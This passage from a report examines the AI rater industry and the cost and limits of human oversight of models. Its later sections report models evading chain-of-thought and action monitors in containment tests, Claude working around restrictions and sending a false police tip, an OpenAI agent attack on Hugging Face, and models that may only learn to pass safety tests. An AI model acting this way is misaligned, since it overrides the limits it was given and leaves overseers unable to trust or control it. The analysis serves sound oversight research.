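GlobalLogic supplies Google with generalist raters and "super raters", who have specialist knowledge. Wired reported in September 2025 that the company had laid off more than 200 people who worked on Google's AI products. Documents seen by Wired suggested that GlobalLogic was using its raters to train a system to rate answers automatically. But raters were also in a dispute with the company over pay and working conditions, which could also explain the layoffs.

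These cuts may have reduced oversight more than training. The Guardian report in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* quotes Google as saying that raters' scores help it measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If Google is right, the laid-off raters had been checking its products, and a more efficient training method would not have made their work unnecessary.

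In July 2025, Scale AI cut about 200 employees, 14% of its staff, and 500 contractors, according to GovTech's *Bay Area AI Company Cuts Staffing Following $14.3B Meta Investment*. Meta had invested $14.3 billion in the company and hired its founder a few weeks earlier. Scale's interim chief executive, Jason Droege, told staff that the company had expanded its generative AI work too quickly and become too bureaucratic.

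Scale had also just lost two important customers, Google and OpenAI, which halted their work with it after the Meta deal, according to Burnaby House. Both compete with Meta, and a vendor's instructions to raters reveal a lot about what a developer plans to train next. Droege's explanation could still be true, since losing large customers would leave Scale with more workers than it needed.

Those customers kept buying feedback after they left Scale, and demand at Handshake tripled overnight. Scale planned to hire in its business and government units. By September, Droege was describing Scale as moving beyond data labelling into applications and services, according to Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025).

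Scale later closed a Dallas team that worked on generalist tasks, such as improving chatbots' writing. It attributed the decision to an industry shift towards expert work, according to TelecomLive's *ScaleAl, in which Mark Zuckerberg invested $14.3 billion, lays off entire team*. That matches xAI's reasoning, but the team had just over a dozen members, and Scale described it as a small experiment.

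### Appen's revenue since 2021

Appen, an Australian data vendor, has a much longer public record because, as a listed company, it must publish its results. The table shows its revenue in US dollars and an estimate of what it paid raters. The estimate comes from Appen's gross margin, which the company calculates by subtracting only "crowd expenses" from revenue.

| Period | Revenue | Estimated crowd expenses |
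|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $447 million | No figure |
| 2022 | $388.5 million | No figure |
| 2023 | $273.0 million | $174 million |
| 2024 | $234.3 million | $142 million |
| 2025 | $230.8 million | $138 million |
| January to September 2025 | $157.3 million | $98 million |
| January to September 2026 | $193.8 million | $118 million |

Appen's revenue fell by $58 million in 2022. Management blamed a weak market for digital advertising, which had led customers to spend less, according to The Motley Fool Australia's *Appen share price crashes on US$239m FY22 loss* (2023). Appen was vulnerable to such cuts because its largest division served just five American technology companies, as Slator's *Appen Decline* explains. ChatGPT came out only on 30 November 2022, so the dates in the first four rows don't fit well with the idea that language models made the company obsolete.

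The fall of $115 million in 2023 is a better candidate. That March, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli released the first version of *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, which became the best-known early evidence that a chatbot could replace cheap raters. They had ChatGPT and Mechanical Turk workers sort tweets and news articles by topic, relevance and point of view, and checked both sets of labels against those of trained research assistants. ChatGPT was more accurate than the workers by about 25 percentage points on average, and each of its labels cost less than a third of a cent, about a thirtieth of the price on Mechanical Turk.

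Buyers of that kind of label had an obvious reason to stop paying people for it. But sorting tweets under written definitions is very different from judging a chatbot's medical advice, and the researchers still needed trained people to check ChatGPT's labels. The study also doesn't show that Appen's customers made the switch in 2023. In Appen's *1H23 results and FY2023 outlook* (2023), management again blamed economic conditions for a 24% fall in revenue in the first half of the year.

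The cause of the 2024 decline is much clearer. On 20 January, Google told Appen that it was ending their contract after a strategic review, and that all projects would stop by 19 March. Appen's *Customer update and FY23 preliminary results* (2024) put the contract at $82.8 million, or 30% of the previous year's revenue, and reported that the company had no prior knowledge of the decision. According to PPC Land's *Appen faces $82.8 Million contract termination from Google*, many of the raters on the contract judged the quality of search results, and thousands would lose their jobs.

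The survey of American data workers shows that Google still had raters at Telus and GlobalLogic in 2025, so it was still paying people to judge its products, though perhaps fewer than before. Excluding Google, Appen's revenue rose by 16% in 2024, mostly because of work on generative AI, according to Appen's *FY24 results and FY25 outlook* (2025).

Appen's revenue fell by about $213 million between 2021 and 2024. Google's departure cost it $69 million of revenue in 2024, and growth elsewhere made up $30 million of that. Chatbots can hardly explain the 2022 fall, so over those years they cost Appen at most roughly the $115 million it lost in 2023. The true figure is probably well below that, since customers had begun cutting their budgets before chatbots could do the work.

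Appen's later results are better evidence that simple labelling is declining. In 2025, its revenue outside China, excluding Google, fell by 21%, while its revenue in China rose by 75%, according to Appen's *FY25 results and FY26 outlook* (2026). In the first half of 2026, revenue fell by 27% outside China and rose by 80% within it. Appen's *H1 FY26 results* (2026) attributed the fall to "lower volumes from traditional work", which new projects in coding, science, finance and robotics had not yet offset.

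Rising totals could hide this pattern at other vendors. But Appen doesn't define "traditional" work or explain who does it now. Its customers may have given that work to language models, moved it to a cheaper vendor or stopped wanting it.

In China, by contrast, developers spent about three times as much with Appen in 2025 as in 2023, even though AI feedback was available to them throughout. Some of the work helped Chinese technology companies expand abroad.

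However, revenue growth overstates how much raters benefit. Appen's total revenue rose by 34% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Quartr's *Appen (APX) investor relations material*, but its margins imply that crowd expenses rose by only about 25%. One reason may be that Appen increasingly sells prebuilt datasets, which it can resell without paying for new labels.

### What the terms of a project reward

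After the first calibration batches, a developer can expand or stop a project at short notice. Appen's results show how much a vendor's revenue can swing. Its business outside China brought in about $41 million in the last quarter of 2025 and about $20 million in the first quarter of 2026, judging by its profit margin and growth rates. Some of that drop is seasonal. But with two months of 2026 left, Appen's forecast for the year's revenue still spanned $30 million, because projects can start suddenly and grow fast.

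A vendor in that position can't promise anyone steady work, so it passes the risk on to raters. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026), a Chinese version of Dzieza's feature, follows Katya, the former journalist, beyond her first cancelled project. Mercor offered her another job on a Sunday evening, with an induction 45 minutes after she signed the contract. Managers would announce that new tasks were coming in half an hour, and raters rushed to claim them before they ran out. This favors raters who are free at that moment and work quickly, and they may not be the most accurate.

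Most of the contractors in these accounts are paid by the hour, but time limits give them an incentive to rush, as payment per task would. One retail expert's limit was cut from eight hours per task to five, and then to three and a half. At $50 an hour, the cost of her time would fall from $400 a task to $175 without any change in her hourly rate. The developer or vendor pays less for each task, but the contractor also puts less thought into it.

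She responded by asking Copilot and ChatGPT how to write a question they couldn't answer. She then had another chatbot check whether the result sounded like AI and rewrite it if it did. Vendors forbid this, and their staff described filtering out AI-written work as a constant battle.

A screenwriter on another Mercor project turned off the monitoring software while he read instructions, and kept working unpaid when he ran over the time limit. Suppose a task takes five hours but raters record only three and a half. The vendor's records then make three and a half hours look like enough, so the vendor has no reason to relax the limit. Raters effectively earn 30% less per hour than the advertised rate.

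The tests used to accept or reject work can also distort it. Some developers want only tasks that their model fails, so raters have to write questions it gets wrong. The model might fail a question because it poses an unusual stock-control problem, but it might also fail because the question is ambiguous or its rubric contains a wrong answer, and someone has to check which. On Mercor's projects, some raters write rubrics, others grade the rubrics, and others use them to judge a model's answers, so a mistake can pass from one rater to the next.

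Developers seldom publish their acceptance tests, but a hypothetical example shows how such a test can miss errors. Suppose a reviewer rechecks 100 labels from each batch, and the developer rejects the batch if the reviewer finds more than 15 errors. If the reviewer recognises every error, this is a good test, because a batch with 10% of its labels wrong will pass 96% of the time and one with 20% wrong will pass only 13% of the time. But if the reviewer shares half of the raters' mistakes, the worse batch will appear to have an error rate of 10% and will also pass 96% of the time.

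Vendors lose money on rejected work, so they have a reason to tell raters to give the answers reviewers expect. On questions of value, that would remove disagreement a developer might want to know about.

Higher label efficiency would make better checks affordable. The developer in the budget example could pay an expert $12 per pair to judge all 20,000 pairs again without seeing the original judgments. This would cost $240,000, just over a quarter of the $900,000 it saved.

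Developers also protect themselves by using several vendors at once. Google has used Appen, Telus and GlobalLogic, and Meta has used Mercor and Sama while owning nearly half of Scale. This lets a developer compare the quality of the vendors' work and continue if one fails. But many raters work for more than one vendor, so two vendors' labels may agree partly because some of the same people produced them.

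### Meta's changes of vendor

Three of the largest recent disruptions to raters' work involved Meta as the customer.

In November 2025, Mercor told thousands of contractors that a large Meta project was over, then offered them similar work for less money, according to Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*. If the work was as similar as the contractors thought, there was still demand for it. The cancellation let Mercor lower their pay, which would have been harder mid-project.

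Meta then paused its work with Mercor after attackers reached Mercor through its software supply chain in March 2026. 茄子 reports that the pause was still in force in July. Mercor's revenue still grew, so other customers more than made up for what Meta had stopped buying.

Sama's raters in Kenya had no such protection. In April 2026, the company laid off more than 1,000 people after Meta ended a contract for AI training and content moderation. Meta's decision followed allegations of privacy violations involving its smart glasses, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Sama Lays Off Over 1,000 Workers in Kenya*. Arends (2026), in *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, interviewed one of the raters, who had worked from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. Sama's software recorded her attendance, and Meta, which did not employ her, used its own system to track her productivity and even her bathroom breaks.

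The security incident and the privacy allegations were unrelated to how many labels training needs, so these lost jobs are not evidence that training has become more efficient.

Changing vendors can still affect quality. After months of working with the same raters, a developer knows which of them are reliable, and the raters know what its guidelines mean in awkward cases. A developer that switches loses much of this knowledge and has to pay for new calibration batches. The loss matters more when the developer is buying only 20,000 labels, because the new raters' early mistakes are a larger share of the total.

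### Mercor's purchase of Deeptune

On 9 July 2026, Mercor announced its purchase of Deeptune, whose team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications. According to 茄子, some researchers expect RL environments like these to replace human feedback for some purposes. Mercor depends on the developers who would make that change, so the purchase looks partly like a way to protect itself against it.

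Foody offers a different explanation, that evaluation creates demand for environments and Mercor can now sell both. Mercor tests AI agents on a company's real workflows, and he argues that the results show where practice in a realistic environment would help a model.

The environments need a lot of human work too. Mercor runs what it calls "world-building" projects, in which a team of lawyers, bankers or consultants plays the staff of an imaginary company, such as a mining firm deciding whether to enter the data-centre business. The team gets its own email, calendar and chat accounts and produces a hundred or more documents. One participant recalled working 16 hours a day for several days. A second team then uses the documents to write tasks that the model fails, along with rubrics and ideal answers.

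Deeptune's software can supply the imitation applications, but it doesn't supply believable accounts for a mining company. So the purchase is better evidence of a change in what raters make than of a developer needing fewer of them. But the change makes their work less regular, because developers can reuse a finished world.

### Which decisions become public

The cases above are public because they were dramatic. Journalists are likely to hear about it when a company dismisses 500 people by email. A developer that adopts a better training method and orders 20,000 comparisons instead of 200,000 has no reason to announce it. Its raters would find fewer tasks and might not know which developer had cut its order. Growth is also easy to miss. Appen's business in China tripled in two years and got far less attention than the loss of one contract.

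Companies also choose which reasons to give for cuts. Scale blamed overexpansion for the July 2025 layoffs and the move to expert work for the Dallas closure. Ettinger reports in *AI firm fires 1,000 contractors* that Scale attributed an earlier cut of more than 1,000 contractors only to a "shift in business strategy", which it did not define. Any of these reasons may be true, but investors would much rather hear that a company is moving to expert work than that it has lost customers.

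Scale also dismissed members of its red team in 2025, citing poor performance. Two of them disputed that reason, according to Burnaby House. The team looked for harmful behaviour in models, so the reason for the dismissals matters for oversight, but outsiders can't establish it.

A company's later actions are usually better evidence of its motives than its announcement. xAI said it wanted specialists and then spent months recruiting them, which makes its explanation fairly believable. Google ended a contract for search raters but kept using raters from other vendors, so it probably wanted a different or cheaper supplier more than it wanted to do without human raters.

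## Human checking of trained models: how much is needed and who pays

More efficient training doesn't reduce the work of checking the finished model. The number of answers a developer has to examine to show that the model rarely gives dangerous advice depends on how rare that failure needs to be.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model gives dangerous medical advice in a fraction p of its answers, and a reviewer checks n answers chosen at random. The chance that all n are safe is

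(1 − p)ⁿ.

If that chance is below 5% for some value of p, a clean result lets the developer rule out that value with 95% confidence. The upper bound on the failure rate is therefore the value of p that makes the chance exactly 5%. Taking logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If a model passes n randomly chosen checks without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean checks, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%, and showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean checks. The number of checks needed does not depend on how many labels were used to train the model.

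At $5 each, those checks would cost $150,000. That is 15% of the original $1 million training bill in the budget example, but more than the $100,000 the developer would need for training labels after a tenfold gain.

Even 30,000 checks may not be enough, because a good model can still fail a check by chance. A model that fails once in 100,000 answers is ten times better than the target, yet it has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 30,000 checks. A test that allows one failure needs about 47,000 checks, and one that allows two needs about 63,000.

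The rule also holds only if the reviewer recognises every failure. A reviewer who notices only half of them would need 60,000 clean checks, and no number of checks will reveal a failure that every reviewer mistakes for a good answer. Wen and colleagues found that RLHF made people more likely to accept wrong answers, so developers can't assume that reviewers will reliably recognise failures.

A random sample contains few unusual questions. If medical questions in Welsh make up 1% of what users ask, a sample of 30,000 contains about 300 of them, enough at best to show that the model's failure rate on those questions is below 1%. Each new version of the model also needs its own checks, so if cheaper labels let a developer release twice as many versions, it will need twice as much checking.

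### Checking the most suspicious answers

A developer can find more failures for the same money by having people check the answers most likely to be bad. For example, a million answers might include 100 failures, and a screening model might flag 10,000 answers that contain 80 of them. Reviewers would then find an average of one failure for every 125 flagged answers they read, compared with one for every 10,000 answers picked at random.

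This is a good way to find problems to fix, but under the rule of three the developer still needs 30,000 random checks with no failures to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. The 990,000 answers that the screening model doesn't flag still contain 20 failures, or about one in 50,000. If the developer blocks everything the model flags, the chance that 30,000 random checks of the remaining answers find no failures rises from 5% to about 55%. Better training also raises this chance without reducing the number of checks needed.

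### Using people to correct an AI grader

Savings are much larger when the developer wants to know an average, such as the share of answers that are helpful. An AI grader can score every answer, and people can score a random sample to measure how far off the grader is.

For example, an AI grader approves 92% of 100,000 answers. People then grade a random sample of 2,000 of those answers and approve 85%, while the grader approved 91% of the same sample. The grader's approval rate was six points too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate for all 100,000 is 86%. The correction works even if the grader has a consistent bias, as long as the people don't share it.

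The precision of the estimate depends on ρ, the correlation between the AI grader's scores and people's scores. If the AI scores are weighted optimally and greatly outnumber the human ones, the human sample can shrink to about 1 − ρ² times its original size with no loss of precision. The table starts from 10,000 human grades, which measure a percentage to within about one point.

| Correlation between grader and people | Human grades needed |
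|---|---|
| No AI grader | 10,000 |
| 0.4 | 8,400 |
| 0.6 | 6,400 |
| 0.8 | 3,600 |
| 0.9 | 1,900 |
| 0.95 | 975 |

Cutting the human sample tenfold requires a correlation of about 0.95 between the AI's grades and the human grades. The AI judges in the legal experiment had correlations of only 0.38 and 0.61 with the lawyers' rankings. If those correlations also held for individual grades, using the judges would reduce the human sample by 14% and 37%.

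Using a model as a grader reduces human checking much less when failures are rare. The screening model above catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags only about 1% of good answers, but nearly everything it flags is fine, so its correlation with the true failures is only 0.08. Using it as a grader in this way would reduce the human sample by less than 1%.

### What developers disclose about spending

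Nobody appears to have published evidence that a developer moved money from training labels to oversight. OpenAI's plans for training data have leaked, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish how many people it employs on evaluation and red teaming, how many hours they work or what they cost, so outsiders can't compare the two budgets or tell whether money moved between them.

The largest public figure comes from Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting company, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation. Anthropic's share averages $200 million a year, about 1% of what it was spending on compute in the first half of 2026. Some of the money may go to tools and recruitment, so the figure is a poor guide to the amount of checking.

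The timing suggests that the money was a response to incidents. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic made its own commitment in the same month. Spending on training data was also rising, so there is no sign that savings on data funded the oversight.

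Outside testing had also been growing for years before Asghari and colleagues reported their tenfold saving. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI named the British and American AI safety institutes and three private organisations among those that had tested its o3 model. Four developers gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

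### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, both companies began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had argued for this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Testing only the final version of a model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the failure arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model.

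METR's team at Anthropic started first, as Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models as they work.

| Evaluator | Developer | People and time | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people | Risk assessments |
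| Accenture | Anthropic | No figure | Red teaming, tests of safeguards and of whether models behave as intended |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks | Quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour |
| METR | OpenAI | No figure | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and tests of its monitors |
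| Goodfire | OpenAI | No figure | Monitoring and debugging of training runs |

These teams are too small to do routine checking. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people who will work about 4,000 hours in total. If they only checked answers, at five minutes each, they would check about 50,000, enough to apply the rule of three once. Their time is better spent finding out whether the developer's own checks work.

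Evaluators are funded in different ways. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, although it says pooled or government funding would be better. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture therefore has a commercial relationship to protect as well as a fee. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment. METR has received philanthropic funding through The Audacious Project. The arrangements for Apollo Research and Goodfire are harder to establish. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI, whose researchers are the main audience for its findings.

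Anthropic aims to produce a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including with funding, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR's access at Anthropic is similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can remove certain kinds of sensitive information and decides what falls into those categories. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers got METR's conclusions about risk and a description of what was missing, but they couldn't check the reasoning.

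METR has still been able to disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the threshold Anthropic set as an early warning.

OpenAI's terms are tighter. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask to see more, but OpenAI decides, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An unredacted report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk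 to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Some critics think more access wouldn't solve the main problem. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its examiners. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close socially to the people it assesses, and has only the authority that Anthropic lets it keep. The criticism of its authority seems right to the extent that METR's access depends on a voluntary commitment. METR's findings could still be right, though, and an evaluator that publishes an unwelcome finding gives outsiders information they would otherwise lack.

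Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises the separate difficulty that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A model that does well on a safety test may only have learned to do well on that test. Paying for more evaluators won't help much until researchers know what to measure.

### Monitors and the failures they miss

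Most checking of AI agents at work is already automatic. Typically, one model reads another's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that an alert can trigger an automatic safeguard or a review by a person. People therefore mainly see what the monitor has flagged.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended reading models' written reasoning as a promising safety method but warned that it was imperfect and might not last. Tests described in UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) now support that warning. Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. Recent models that testers told to escape from weak simulated containment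 also got past a monitor more often when it could see only their actions. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write that some properties monitors depend on are weakening faster than they expected.

These results come from tests, some of which told the model to misbehave, so they don't measure how often models evade monitors in ordinary use. But they make a drop in alerts harder to interpret, because the agents may be behaving better or the monitor may be missing more.

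A developer can test a monitor by planting failures and seeing whether it catches them. By the rule of three, a monitor that catches all of 300 planted attacks probably misses fewer than 1% of attacks like those. Inventing new kinds of attack takes skill, but not necessarily many people. In an exercise that METR (2026) described in March, one staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic has since fixed some of them, and none seriously undermined the main claims in the company's risk report on the model it was then using.

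Real incidents show how long a failure can go unnoticed. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

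More reviewers might not have found the tip much sooner. Reviewers who read a random 1% of test runs have a 1% chance of seeing any particular run. It would probably have worked better to have a person read automatic alerts sent whenever a model submitted a form to an outside website. Anthropic took a more drastic step and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which prevents such failures without anyone needing to spot them.

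### What the law requires

Most of the spending described so far is voluntary. Anthropic says it and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Such a pledge can push a developer to spend more, but a developer short of money can also spend less.

The EU's AI Act creates firmer duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An amendment postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

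Even then, the law will rarely specify how much human work is enough. One exception is that when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exemptions. For other high-risk systems, an employer could assign one trained person to oversee thousands of decisions and argue that this is adequate.

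The developer's customers will also pay much of the cost of human checking. A bank that uses a language model to assess loans would have to pay the people who oversee those decisions, however much the developer saved on training labels.

The amendment didn't postpone the separate rules for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. These developers must evaluate their models, partly by trying to provoke bad behaviour, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). For OpenAI, 3% of 2025 revenue would be about $393 million, nearly four times the $100 million of extra human checking considered earlier. The risk of such a fine gives a company a good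 reason to test its models, but the law doesn't set a minimum number of human checks, so the company can automate most of the testing.

### Whether automated checking improves oversight

The best argument for automation is that people can't read enough answers to find very rare failures. For $150,000, a developer can buy 30,000 human checks at $5 each or 15 million AI checks at a cent each. If a model fails once in 100,000 answers, the human checkers will probably find no failures, while an AI checker that detects only half of them will find about 75.

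However, if the checker wrongly flags 1% of good answers, people will have to read 150,000 false alarms, at a cost of $750,000. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce that to $75,000, but a checker that flags fewer answers would probably miss more real failures.

The case against automation is that an AI checker finds only the kinds of failure it can recognise. If it shares a mistake with the model it is checking, 15 million checks are no more likely than one to catch it. People can notice problems nobody thought to look for, but fewer people will be reading the answers if training needs fewer labels.

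Raters who compare answers may also notice strange failures, and a developer that cuts its labels by 90% loses most of this accidental oversight, even if it leaves its formal oversight unchanged. Raters who compare 200,000 pairs read 400,000 answers. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 answers would appear about four times in that set, and the chance that no rater sees it is about 2%. With 20,000 pairs, raters read only 40,000 answers, and that chance rises to 67%. This accidental oversight was never very reliable, because a rater who is choosing the better of two answers may not recognise the failure or may have no way to report it.

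Buying back all that reading would cost the whole $900,000 saving. A cheaper plan is to spend $135,000 of the $150,000 on AI checks and the remaining $15,000 on 3,000 human checks of randomly chosen answers, including ones the AI checker approved. The reviewers should be free to report anything odd, not just failures on a fixed list. If they found nothing, the developer could conclude that failures the reviewers would recognise occur in fewer than about one in 1,000 answers. The developer would still have no good way to find a rarer failure that the AI checker couldn't recognise.
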